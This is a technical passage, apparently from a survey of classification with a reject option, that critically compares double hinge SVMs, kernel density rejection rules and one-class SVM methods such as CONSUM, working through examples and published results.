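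Grandvalet and colleagues proved that this procedure stops after finitely many steps. Its only extra work over an ordinary SVM is tracking five groups instead of three, so it avoids the computational burden they criticized in Fumera and Roli's method. However, the solution is sparse only outside the rejection region. Every training example that the classifier rejects keeps a non-zero weight, so a classifier that abstains often is slower to run.

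### With equal costs, only the threshold differs

When both errors cost 1 and a rejection costs d, the loss for a positive example is max(−(1 − d)f + H(d), −df + H(d), 0). Dividing it by H(d) and writing g = df/H(d) gives max(1 − ((1 − d)/d)g, 1 − g, 0), which is Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss. The two methods therefore train the same classifier up to scale. But Bartlett and Wegkamp abstain when |g| is at most 1/2, the value that gives the best constant in their comparison theorem. The threshold log((1 − d)/d) of Grandvalet and colleagues, converted to the same units, is

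δ = (d/H(d)) log((1 − d)/d).

| Rejection cost d | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Wegkamp's δ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grandvalet and colleagues' δ | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The rules agree at about d = 0.24. The newer rule abstains more often below that value and less often above it. As d approaches 1/2, the rejection regions of Chow's rule and the newer rule shrink to nothing, while the rule with the fixed threshold still rejects.

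The choice of threshold matters for a linear classifier on the running example. At d = 0.45, training with the double hinge loss gives g = 1.31x. The fixed threshold then abstains when x is within 0.38 of zero, which rejects 18% of inputs at an expected cost of 0.167, worse than the 0.159 of never abstaining. The newer threshold abstains when x is within 0.10 of zero, rejects 5% and has an expected cost of 0.157, the same as Chow's rule to three decimals. The example favors the newer rule because the log-odds of η are exactly linear in x here, so the logistic assumption is true. With a very flexible kernel and enough data, g is close to −1, 0 or +1 and both thresholds give the same decisions.

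Amirou, Ould-Abdeslam and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the Classification Cost using SVMs with a Double Hinge Loss*, compared the two rules on simulated data, heartbeats and a forest data set with about 20,000 examples. They computed how many errors disappeared for each additional rejection as d fell from 0.5 to 0.4:

| Data | Errors removed per rejection, δ = 1/2 | Errors removed per rejection, newer threshold |
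|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Heartbeats | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Forest | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The fixed threshold clearly rejects too much in this range, since a rejection costs at least 0.4 and removes only 0.15 to 0.23 errors. But the figures of 0.58 and 0.84 look too high. Chow's result puts the rate between 0.4 and 0.5, and if 84% of the rejected heartbeats would have received the wrong label, the classifier could have done better by reversing those labels. Part of the drop in errors may come from a change in the boundary, since the SVM depends on d, or the figures may be based on a small number of rejected beats.

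### Four medical data sets

Grandvalet and colleagues compared three methods on four small medical data sets: breast tumours (Wdbc), liver disorders, thyroid disease and diabetes among Pima women. The "naive" method was an ordinary SVM with a symmetric threshold chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests on held-out parts of the training set. The other two methods used the double hinge loss, each with one of the two thresholds. All three used Gaussian kernels. The researchers split each data set at random ten times, with 80% for training, and set d = 0.45 because the two double hinge rules differ strongly at that value.

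| Data | Measure | Naive | Bartlett and Wegkamp | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wdbc | Test loss (×100) | 2.9 ± 1.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 | 2.9 ± 1.7 |
| | Rejected | 0.7% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| | Errors, share of all inputs | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Liver | Test loss (×100) | 28.9 ± 5.4 | 30.9 ± 4.0 | 28.8 ± 5.1 |
| | Rejected | 3.3% | 34.5% | 7.9% |
| | Errors, share of all inputs | 27.4% | 15.4% | 25.2% |
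| Thyroid | Test loss (×100) | 4.1 ± 2.9 | 4.4 ± 2.7 | 3.7 ± 2.7 |
| | Rejected | 0.9% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| | Errors, share of all inputs | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Pima | Test loss (×100) | 23.7 ± 1.9 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 23.1 ± 1.3 |
| | Rejected | 7.5% | 24.3% | 6.9% |
| | Errors, share of all inputs | 20.3% | 13.8% | 20.0% |

None of the differences in loss is significant, but the rejection rates differ greatly. On the Liver data, changing the threshold on essentially the same classifier (cross-validation could pick a different kernel width or C for each rule) moved the rejection rate from 34.5% to 7.9%. Compared with the naive method, Bartlett and Wegkamp's threshold removed between 0.25 and 0.40 errors per extra rejection on the four data sets. Each rejection counted as 0.45 of an error, so the extra rejections raised the total loss.

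Grandvalet and colleagues noted that the double hinge methods tend to be more accurate on the inputs they label. This is weak evidence for the double hinge loss, because any classifier becomes more accurate on the inputs it labels when it rejects more doubtful ones. A larger threshold on the ordinary SVM would have had the same effect.

The choice of d made a real gain almost impossible to detect. Where η is 1/2, abstaining at a cost of 0.45 lowers the expected loss by 0.05 compared with guessing, and elsewhere the reduction is smaller. Rejecting 7.9% of the Liver patients can therefore lower the loss of a classifier that picks the more probable label by at most 0.4 points, while the loss varied by about 5 points between splits. Each Liver test set had only 69 patients, so the difference between rejecting 3.3% and 7.9% is about three people. The researchers reported that at lower rejection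 costs the two double hinge methods performed more similarly, and that neither was significantly better than the naive one.

The Liver labels are doubtful too. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Liver Disorders* (1990) page, many researchers have wrongly taken the last column as a diagnosis. It only marks whether the donors meant a record for training or testing, and no column records whether a man had a liver disorder. Grandvalet and colleagues do not say which column they predicted. Their comparison of algorithms may still be valid, but it provides little evidence about diagnosing liver disease.

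### Embedded rejection against a simple threshold

Thresholds on an ordinary SVM's scores fail when the SVM is very flexible and has plenty of data. With a few hundred patients and a kernel width chosen by cross-validation, the scores apparently still reflect uncertainty well enough for a tuned threshold to work.

The results also show that embedded rejection still requires choosing a threshold. Bartlett and Wegkamp's theory permits any δ between 0 and 1 in the limit, but on real data the choice of δ had a larger effect than replacing the hinge loss. One could tune δ by cross-validation for the double hinge loss as well, but the method would then lose much of its simplicity advantage over the naive one.

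Grandvalet and colleagues expected unequal costs to favour their loss, because the naive method must then estimate two thresholds instead of one. They said they were running experiments with unequal costs and larger training sets, but the 2008 paper has no results from them. Tortorella's ROC rule, which finds both thresholds for an already trained SVM, would have been the natural method to compare with theirs. The forest experiment from 2006 suggests that their loss would bring at most a modest gain under unequal costs if the other method's thresholds were well tuned.

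Another criticism, made in *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (2013), is that the double hinge loss keeps rising linearly inside the rejection region, while the real cost there is a constant d. A rejected positive example with a low score is therefore penalised more than one with a high score. A ramp-shaped loss with a flat middle section avoids this but is not convex. In *Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive Linear Programming* (2018), an SVM of this kind had a lower cost than the double hinge SVM on two of five small data sets and a similar cost on the other three. It did better than an ordinary SVM with a threshold on four and about equally well on one. Simple thresholds are still used. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) keeps the weights of its linear classifiers fixed and chooses the thresholds by minimising a combination of errors and rejections.

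### Heartbeats

The main application of the double hinge SVM was to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A premature ventricular contraction is an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Cardiologists count these beats to judge the risk of dangerous rhythms. A day-long recording has about 100,000 beats, so a program that labels most of them and passes the doubtful ones to a person would save a lot of work.

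Zidelmal, Amirou and Belouchrani, in *Using Support Vector Machines (SVMs) with Reject Option for Heartbeat Classification* (2009), used the public MIT-BIH database of half-hour recordings, in which cardiologists have labelled every beat. They described each beat by seven numbers, including the time since the previous beat, the width of the main spike and four coefficients for its shape. They trained with Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss, but fitted Platt's sigmoid to the scores on a validation set and applied Chow's rule to the resulting probabilities. This avoids the dispute over δ but requires setting aside some data for validation.

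With no rejection, the classifier detected more than 98% of the premature beats. When it rejected under 5% of all beats, it detected more than 99% of the premature beats it did not reject. A rise in sensitivity from 98% to 99% means that misses fell from about 20 to about 10 for every thousand premature beats it classified.

They trained a separate classifier for each recording and split that recording's beats into training, validation and test sets. The test beats therefore came from the same patient and the same half hour as the training beats. This makes the test easy, because beats from one heart resemble each other closely. In practice, a cardiologist would have to label some beats from every new patient before a classifier could be trained.

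Zidelmal's doctoral thesis, *Reconnaissance d'arythmies cardiaques par Support Vector Machines (SVMs)* (2012), aimed for a single classifier that works for everyone, using the loss and thresholds of Grandvalet and colleagues. The training set was 1,500 beats from the first five minutes of ten randomly chosen recordings, and the test set was the last 25 minutes of all 33 recordings in the study. The test is harder because 23 of the recordings contributed nothing to training, but the other ten appear in both sets, and the thesis does not report the two groups separately. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *A new hierarchical method for inter-patient heartbeat classification using random projections*, stress the importance of evaluating such systems between patients, with nobody in both sets.

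Sensitivity was again above 98% with no rejection, and it passed 99% when the classifier rejected 1.8% of beats, which gave the lowest overall cost. At that rate, a person would have to check about 1,800 beats from a day-long recording. When a miss cost 1.2 times as much as a false alarm, the rejection region on one recording ran from a score of −0.75 to 0.47, instead of −0.75 to 0.75, so a larger share of the rejected beats would otherwise have been classified as normal.

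Amirou and colleagues, who included Zidelmal, reported the same results in 2014: 98.2% without rejection, and more than 99% at a rejection rate of 1.8%. But they described a selection of 21 recordings, not 33, so it is unclear which data produced the figures. The optimum of 1.8% is also hard to interpret. They traced the curve by varying d from 0.5 down to about 0.1, and apparently used each point's own d as the cost of a rejection. Finding the lowest point on such a curve therefore means comparing costs calculated with different values of d. A hospital that knows its d needs the cost of each method at that one value, including the cost of an ordinary SVM with a tuned threshold. None of the heartbeat studies made that comparison.

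## Rejecting by kernel density estimates

The SVMs in the last two sections do not estimate how common an input is, so they abstain on an unfamiliar one only if the kernel happens to bring its score close to zero. Kernel density estimation does estimate the distribution of the inputs. A classifier can use these estimates to reject both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, with a separate rule for each.

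### The estimate and its bandwidth

For n training examples with D features each, the Gaussian kernel density estimate at an input x is

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σ (2πh²)^(−D/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²)).

Each example contributes a bump with the shape of a normal distribution. The factor in front gives each bump a volume of 1, so the average of the bumps is a probability density. Engineers often call this average a Parzen window estimate, after the statistician Emanuel Parzen. The bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each bump. A small h gives a spike at every example and almost nothing in between, while a large h merges the bumps into one broad hill.

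To estimate η, the classifier computes f̂₊ from the positive examples and f̂₋ from the negative ones, and combines them by Bayes' formula with the class shares p₊ and p₋:

η̂(x) = p₊f̂₊(x) / (p₊f̂₊(x) + p₋f̂₋(x)).

Inserting η̂ into Chow's rule gives a plug-in rule. If both classes use the same h and the class shares come from the training set, η̂ is the sum of the positive bumps divided by the sum of all the bumps. A user can change d without retraining, and can insert new class shares if they are known to be different in practice. But every prediction uses every training example, whereas an SVM uses only its support vectors.

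The second rule abstains where the total density p₊f̂₊ + p₋f̂₋ is below a threshold c. Le Capitaine and Frélicot, in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (2012), credit it to Dubuisson and Masson's *A Statistical Decision Rule with Incomplete Knowledge about Classes* (1993). Dubuisson and Masson called it distance rejection, and engineers adopted it to monitor machines whose faults are not all known in advance.

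### Six points on a line

Take positive examples at 0.5, 1 and 2, negative examples at −2, −1 and 0, and a bandwidth of 0.5. Leaving out the common factor in front, an example at distance u contributes exp(−2u²). At x = 0.25 the contributions are:

- positive: 0.882 + 0.325 + 0.002 = 1.209
- negative: 0.882 + 0.044 + 0.000 = 0.926

So η̂ is 1.209/2.136, or about 0.57, and Chow's rule abstains at d = 0.2. The total density is 0.28, close to its maximum, so the density rule does not reject this input.

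At x = 6 the nearest example is the positive one at 2, which contributes exp(−32), about 10⁻¹⁴. The nearest negative example contributes exp(−72), about 10¹⁷ times less. The estimate η̂ is therefore 1 to seventeen decimal places, and Chow's rule returns +1. The total density is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the density rule abstains at any sensible threshold. With c = 0.01, it abstains when |x| > 3.14, and together the two rules abstain there and between −0.31 and 0.64.

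Chow's rule accepts 6 because dividing by the total density removes all information about its size. Le Capitaine and Frélicot make the same point about class probabilities in general, which cannot separate an input that fits every class from one that fits none because they must sum to one. The early rules that combine both kinds of rejection test the density first and compare classes only for inputs that pass.

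With more than two classes, abstaining completely is often wasteful. If an input clearly belongs to either class 1 or class 2, a classifier can return that pair and rule out class 3. With three classes there are eight possible answers, from the empty set (outlier rejection) to all three classes. Le Capitaine and Frélicot proposed a rule that selects among all eight with a single threshold.

### What a density threshold assumes about outliers

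The density rule looks as if it needs no model of the outliers, but it has one built in. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, made it explicit. Suppose that outliers form an extra class, spread evenly over a region of volume V, and that a share q of all inputs are outliers. An input in the region is more likely to be an outlier than a known case when its density is below

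c = q / (V(1 − q)).

A threshold on the density is therefore the best decision rule for outliers that are equally likely everywhere in the region.

In the running example of two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, suppose that 1% of inputs are outliers spread evenly between −10 and 10. Then c is 0.0005, and an input more than 4.46 from zero is probably an outlier. If any label on an outlier counts as an error, abstaining is better than labelling once the probability of an outlier exceeds d. At d = 0.2, this happens closer to zero, at a distance of 4.03.

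Boatas and colleagues needed the explicit version for catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust and wear out slowly. They had data from only two converters, a fresh one and one aged to the legal emission limit, because ageing a converter on an engine bench is expensive. They computed four features from the engine's control unit and the oxygen sensors, and these features separated the two converters well. They estimated both densities with Parzen windows and set d to 0.3 and the density threshold to 0.02.

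Most converters on the road are somewhere between the two, and some are worse than the limit. An ordinary density threshold rejects both kinds as unfamiliar, although only the first is legal. So Boatas and colleagues defined two regions with outliers spread evenly across each, one on the fresh side of the worn converter and one beyond it. An unfamiliar input in the first region counts as a good converter of unknown age, and one in the second as worse than the limit. They had not yet measured false alarm rates and called for road and endurance tests. They also noted that such regions are hard to draw when there are many features.

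### Two early uses

Christopher Bishop used the density of the inputs to decide when to trust a neural network in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). A network may pass every test before installation and still meet inputs in service that differ from its training data. Training gives a reason to expect trouble there. A network that minimises the squared error is, with enough data, minimising

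∫ (y(x) − E[t | x])² p(x) dx

plus a constant, where y(x) is its output, E[t | x] is the average target at x and p(x) is the density of the inputs. Errors count in proportion to p(x), so the network can be badly wrong where p(x) is tiny at almost no cost. In the running example, only about 1.7 inputs in a million fall between 5.5 and 6.5. An output that is off by 1 throughout that interval raises the average squared error by 0.0000017.

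Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of an input's novelty, studied how it relates to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated it on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. A low density is a reason to doubt the output, but it is a poor estimate of the error. A network may extrapolate correctly into a region with no training data, as any sensible classifier does at 6 in the running example, and it may be unreliable in a dense region where the targets are noisy.

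In medicine, one class is often too rare to learn. In *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms*, Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues (1995) wanted a program to point out possible masses to radiologists, who then had about three million mammograms a year to read in the UK. The available databases contained few abnormal cases, and a network trained on squared error would ignore them. They therefore learned a description of normal tissue from the many mammograms without masses, and flagged whatever did not fit it. They published a sample of early results on a standard database, which is much weaker evidence than a screening trial.

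The better argument for leaving out the abnormal class is that a handful of masses is too few to estimate their density. Rarity alone would not justify it. If one region in 200 contains a mass, and a certain appearance is ten times as common among masses as in normal tissue, the probability of a mass given that appearance is 10/209, or about 5%. A classifier with equal error costs labels the region normal, but one with a high enough cost for a miss flags it.

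However, ignoring the masses also has a drawback. Suppose that a feature follows a standard normal distribution in normal tissue and a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in masses. A density threshold that flags 5% of normal tissue flags values beyond ±1.96. It therefore flags −2.5, which masses almost never produce, but not 1.9, which is about twelve times as common among masses as in normal tissue.

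The same reasoning applies to fault diagnosis, where engineers can rarely collect examples of every fault. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (Smyth and Mellstrom) combined kernel density estimates with mixture models, which describe a density as a sum of a few simple distributions. On a NASA diagnosis task, the combined model, unlike conventional classifiers, detected data from faults absent from its training set.

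### How quickly a plug-in rule approaches Chow's rule

Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out how errors in η̂ increase the classifier's risk.

1. The plug-in rule differs from Chow's rule at x only if η and η̂ are on opposite sides of d or of 1 − d. If η̂ is never wrong by more than t, this can happen only where η is within t of d or 1 − d.
2. The extra cost of a wrong decision at x is small when η is close to the edge. Abstaining costs d and labelling x as −1 costs η, so the wrong choice between them costs |η − d| more, which is at most t. The same holds at 1 − d.
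3. The total extra cost is therefore at most t × [P(|η(X) − d| ≤ t) + P(|η(X) − (1 − d)| ≤ t)].

Under the margin condition that Bartlett and Wegkamp later used for their SVM, both probabilities are at most c t^α, and the bound becomes 2c t^(1+α). If η̂ is sometimes wrong by more than t, the bound grows by at most the probability that this happens.

In the running example with d = 0.2, about 32% of inputs have η within 0.1 of one of the two edges. If the estimate of η is always accurate to 0.1, its excess risk is at most 0.032. With an accuracy of 0.01, only about 3% of inputs are that close to an edge, and the excess risk is at most about 0.0003. Making the estimate ten times as accurate makes the bound about a hundred times smaller, because α is 1 here.

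The rate at which t shrinks with more data depends on the estimator and the number of features. If η is twice differentiable and the data are not too sparse in any region of interest, a kernel estimate can reach an error of order n^(−2/(4 + D)), up to logarithms. With α = 1, the excess risk falls like n^(−4/(4 + D)). Reducing it tenfold takes about 18 times as much data with one feature, 3,200 times as much with ten, and 3 × 10¹³ times as much with 50. In Bartlett and Wegkamp's bound for the double hinge loss, the number of features matters only through the richness of the class of score functions. However, if that class is too simple to represent the ideal score well, it adds an error that more data cannot remove.

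### Setting the error rate in advance

A user who cannot specify a rejection cost may be able to specify acceptable error rates. *Classification with Confidence* (Lei, 2014) seeks the classifier that abstains least often while mislabelling at most a share α₊ of the positives and α₋ of the negatives. The solution again puts two thresholds on η, which can be estimated by any method, including kernel density estimation.

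Lei's method sets the thresholds on examples that were not used to fit the estimate. With 99 held-out positives and a 5% limit on how often a positive is classified as −1, t₊ is the fifth smallest of their η̂ values. A new positive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls below t₊ with probability at most 5%. The classifier returns −1 only below t₊. The method sets the threshold for +1 from the negatives in the same way, and if t₊ is the lower of the two, the classifier abstains between them.

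In the running example, with limits of 5% and exact η, the classifier abstains where |x| is at most 0.645. That rejects 31% of inputs and corresponds to Chow's rule with d = 0.216. With limits above 15.9%, it never needs to abstain.

The guarantee holds however bad the density estimate is, so it is attractive when the bandwidth is in doubt. A bad estimate leads to more abstentions. But the limits apply to the error rate over each whole class, not over the inputs that get a label. If η̂ were pure noise, the classifier would abstain on 90% of inputs, mislabel 5% of each class and correctly label another 5%, so it would meet both limits with half of its labels wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it does not protect against outliers.

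### Choosing the bandwidth

With six training examples, the result depends almost entirely on the bandwidth h. The table shows the earlier calculation for four bandwidths at d = 0.2. The last column gives a common criterion for choosing h, which is the average log density at the six examples, with each density estimated from the other five. Higher values are better.

| Bandwidth h | Chow's rule abstains between | Training examples rejected, of 6 | Total density at −1.5 | Total density at 6 | Leave-one-out score |
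|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 and 0.28 | 0 | 0.000005 | 0 | −31.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.31 and 0.64 | 2 | 0.16 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −2.71 |
| 1 | −0.90 and 1.15 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.00002 | −2.04 |
| 2 | −2.74 and 3.08 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.007 | −2.03 |

At h = 0.1, the density rule with c = 0.01 rejects −1.5, halfway between two negative examples, while the class probabilities used by Chow's rule are close to 0 or 1 everywhere. At h = 2, Chow's rule abstains on every training example. The criterion rules out h = 0.1 but gives nearly the same result for h = 1 and h = 2, although h = 2 leads to twice as many rejected examples. It also measures how well the estimate fits the density of all inputs together, not where η crosses 0.2 and 0.8.

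More data does not cure a bandwidth that is too wide. A kernel estimate of a normal distribution with variance 1 converges to a normal distribution with variance 1 + h², because the bumps blur it. In the running example this divides the log-odds by 1 + h², and the rejection region becomes 1 + h² times as wide:

| Bandwidth h, unlimited data | Abstains within this distance of 0 | Rejected | Expected cost |
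|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (Chow's rule) | 0.693 | 33% | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 42% | 0.114 |
| 1 | 1.386 | 64% | 0.137 |
| 2 | 3.466 | 99% | 0.199 |

The bandwidth h has to shrink as the sample size n grows. Blurring causes a systematic error proportional to h², and the random error has a variance proportional to 1/(n h^D), where D is the dimension of the data. Balancing the squared systematic error against this variance gives an h of order n^(−1/(4 + D)). The constant in front depends on the unknown density, so in practice people tune h by cross-validation, preferably on the expected cost of the final classifier.

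### The units of measurement

The value of a density depends on the units of the features. If a program measures a length in millimetres instead of centimetres, the density at every input falls by a factor of 10, and with four such lengths it falls by a factor of 10,000. A threshold of 0.02 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of the features. Setting the threshold c to reject a chosen share of held-out examples, say 5%, removes this problem, provided that the bandwidth h changes with the units too.

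It does not help when the change of scale is uneven, as it is with a logarithm. Suppose that a blood test gives a concentration whose logarithm follows a standard normal distribution, and that we know its density exactly. Rejecting the 5% of patients with the lowest density gives:

| Scale | Rejects below | Rejects above |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Raw concentration | 0.026 | 5.2 |

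On the raw scale, a concentration of 0.05 is normal and 6 is an outlier, while on the logarithmic scale the reverse is true. The two analysts applied the same rule to the same patients, but each assumed that outliers are evenly spread on the scale they used. These assumptions differ because outliers spread evenly over the raw concentrations are not spread evenly over the logarithms. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming how outliers are distributed, and data on normal patients cannot show which assumption is right.

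Changing the scale does not affect Chow's rule, because it multiplies both class densities at an input by the same factor, which cancels in η. A kernel estimate of η still changes a little, because kernels that are round on one scale are elongated on the other.

### Many features

In his 1986 textbook on density estimation, Bernard Silverman calculated how many examples a kernel estimate needs, even with the best possible bandwidth, to bring its mean squared relative error below 0.1 at the peak of a standard normal distribution. It needs 4 examples with one feature, 19 with two, 768 with five and 842,000 with ten.

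A classifier may need fewer training examples, since it only has to put η̂ on the right side of d and 1 − d, but extra features can damage η̂ as well. Suppose the running example gains ten features that are pure noise with standard deviation 1, and h stays at 0.5. An input's squared distances to the training examples now vary so much that the exponents in the bumps have a standard deviation of about 15. The nearest example often outweighs all the others combined, so η̂ is close to 0 or 1 nearly everywhere and Chow's rule hardly ever abstains. The classes still overlap, but η̂ no longer reflects this. A wider bandwidth restores the averaging but blurs the one useful feature, which is the trade-off in the second table. Giving each feature its own bandwidth can help if there is enough data to find out which features matter.

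The density rule fails less obviously, by accepting inputs unlike any in the training data. With 100 independent standard normal features, almost every input lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre, and under one in 100,000 lies closer than 7, so an input at the centre is very unusual. Yet the centre's squared distance to a typical training example is about 100, compared with about 200 for an ordinary new input. With h = 1, a typical bump is e⁵⁰ times higher at the centre than at an ordinary input, so a density threshold low enough to accept real data also accepts the centre. A blank or averaged image can pass such a test for much the same reason.

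Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have features, which makes all of these figures less severe. Later methods estimate densities on the features inside a deep network instead of on raw inputs. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* avoids density estimation. Its one-class SVM learns only a region that contains most of the data, which is an easier problem because it doesn't require estimating how the density varies inside that region.

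## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs with one-class SVMs: CONSUM

*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) describes in full the one-class SVM, which needs only unlabelled examples of familiar inputs.

### Separating the data from the origin

An ordinary SVM separates two classes. The one-class SVM has only one, so it separates the examples from the origin of the space into which the kernel maps them. Writing Φ(x) for the point to which the kernel maps x, training on m examples solves

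minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The result is a score Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), and an input is inside the region if its score is at least ρ. Separating the data from the origin makes sense with a Gaussian kernel, because an input unlike every training example has kernel values close to zero with all of them. Its score is therefore close to the origin's score of zero.

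The user sets ν, a number between 0 and 1. At the solution, the weights αᵢ of the m training examples add up to 1, and none is above 1/(νm). Every example outside the region has this maximum weight, so at most νm examples can be outside. For the weights to add up to 1, at least νm examples must have a non-zero weight, and the examples that do are the support vectors. With m = 100 and ν = 0.05, at most five examples are outside the region and at least five are support vectors.

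At ν = 1 every weight has to be 1/m, and the score is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. For smaller ν, the score no longer follows the density. With training examples at 0, 1 and 6 and the kernel exp(−(x − z)²/2), a density estimate gives the example at 6 a lower value than the other two, 0.33 against 0.54. The one-class SVM with ν = 1/3 gives it more weight than the others, 0.445 against 0.277 each, and all three examples get the same score of 0.445. The accepted region then has a separate part at 6. The parameter ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples left out, and the actual share can be much lower. Here the example at 6 falls outside only when ν is above about 0.75.

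This behaviour is harmless with a lot of data. If the width of the Gaussian shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the score converges to the true density capped at a fixed level. The region therefore converges to the set of inputs whose density is above that level, although the score does not reflect how the density varies inside it. Thresholding the density aims at the same set, so the one-class SVM also depends on the units and scales of the features.

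David Tax and Robert Duin started from a different picture, the smallest sphere that encloses most of the examples. They called it the support vector data description. With a Gaussian kernel it is the same method. The squared distance from Φ(x) to the sphere's centre Σ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ) is

K(x, x) − 2 Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + a constant,

and K(x, x) is always 1, so a limit on the distance is a limit on the one-class SVM's score.

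Both methods are hard to tune because, without examples of outliers, nothing shows when a region is too large. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, proposed generating artificial outliers spread evenly around the data. According to *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, more recent research has focused on resistance to outliers in the training data, learned features (including those of deep networks), and faster training.

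### One region per class

A single one-class SVM can only filter out unfamiliar inputs. With one region for each class, a classifier can also detect ambiguity:

- in the positive region only: label +1
- in the negative region only: label −1
- in both regions: reject as ambiguous
- in neither region: reject as an outlier

Some recognition systems use the same regions but do not reject inputs that fall in more than one. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes one by Heflin and colleagues that returns every label whose region contains the input, and one by Pritsos and Stamatatos that returns the most confident label.

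A drawback of training the two regions separately with a single ν is that the treatment of ambiguous inputs and of outliers cannot be set independently. In the running example of two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, suppose that each region is an interval centred on its class mean and leaves out a share ν of that class. At d = 0.25, the expected cost is lowest when ν is about 9%. The positive region then runs from −0.693 to 2.693 and the negative one from −2.693 to 0.693. The classifier abstains in the overlap, where |x| is below 0.693, and also where |x| is above 2.693. Chow's rule abstains only where |x| is below 0.549. Narrowing the overlap to that range would mean shrinking both regions, and the classifier would then reject more ordinary inputs on the outer sides.

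Hanczar and Sebag's CONSUM fits a region for each class in a single constrained quadratic problem. The constraints cover errors and rejections and link the two regions, so each region's boundary depends on examples from both classes. Hanczar and Sebag solve the problem with an adapted version of sequential minimal optimisation, a standard SVM algorithm that updates two weights at a time.

### Testing with artificial and real outliers

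Hanczar and Sebag tested CONSUM on artificial and real data. They examined how sensitive it is to its hyper-parameters, the settings the user chooses before training, and reported that it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

A test of outlier rejection needs outliers, and the easiest ones to generate are spread evenly over a region, like those that Tax and Duin proposed for tuning. This choice favours methods that enclose the data. The share of uniform outliers that a classifier accepts is simply the share of the sampled volume that it labels. In the running example, suppose that 10% of the inputs are outliers, that any label on an outlier costs 1 and that abstaining costs 0.25. The two separate intervals described above then compare with Chow's rule as follows:

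| Outliers | Expected cost, Chow's rule | Expected cost, two intervals |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.127 | 0.140 |
| 10%, spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| 10%, from a third class with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.219 |

The intervals perform clearly best when the outliers are uniformly distributed. When the outliers come from a third class close to the positive one, the intervals assign a label to 91% of them instead of rejecting them, and do slightly worse than a rule that ignores outliers.

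Uniform outliers also become easier to detect as the number of features grows. If a region spans half the range of every feature, a uniform outlier lands in it half the time with one feature, but about once in a thousand with ten. Real unfamiliar inputs, by contrast, usually resemble familiar ones in most respects.

Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues, in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine*, ran a harder test. They trained a model on examples of one letter of the alphabet, each described by 16 numbers, and asked it to tell new examples of that letter from the other 25 letters. They repeated this for every letter and measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. With a Gaussian kernel, the medians were:

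| Method | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.07 |
| Enclosing sphere | 0.11 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.18 |
| Slab SVM (their own) | 0.39 |

The one-class SVM did little better than chance, but the figures for the existing methods may be too low. The sphere and the one-class SVM give the same region when their parameters match, so the gap between 0.07 and 0.11 must come from the parameter search or the software. The task is also harder than CONSUM's because the model is trained without a second class.

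The slab SVM sets both a lower and an upper limit on the score, and rejects inputs outside them. A high score means that an input is similar to many training examples, but with many features, a point near the centre of the data can score higher than nearly any real example. A lower limit alone would accept such a point.

### Why an SVM can label inputs arbitrarily far away

CONSUM needs two new regions because the ordinary SVM has no guaranteed outer boundary. With a Gaussian kernel, each support vector affects the score only nearby, so far from all the support vectors the score is close to the constant b. If b is positive, the classifier labels everything sufficiently far away +1. Mendes Júnior and colleagues proved that the positive region is bounded if and only if b is negative, and the same argument works for any kernel that falls to zero with distance.

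A negative b helps to reject outliers in the one-versus-all design, which trains a separate SVM for each class with all the other classes as negatives. An input that is negative for every SVM is classified as "unknown". This is the usual approach to open-set recognition, in which inputs may belong to classes that were absent from training. A negative b doesn't help a single two-class SVM to reject outliers, because every distant input then gets the label −1.

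The Specialized SVM makes b negative by adding a term to the training objective:

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + λb.

A larger λ pushes b down. In the dual of an ordinary SVM, the weights of the positive examples must have the same total as those of the negative examples. With the new term, the positive total must exceed the negative one by λ. The rest of the problem is unchanged, so it is still convex and existing SVM solvers need only a small modification.

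Two training examples are enough to see the effect. Put a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1, and use the kernel exp(−(x − z)²/2) with a large C. The solution has b = −0.568λ:

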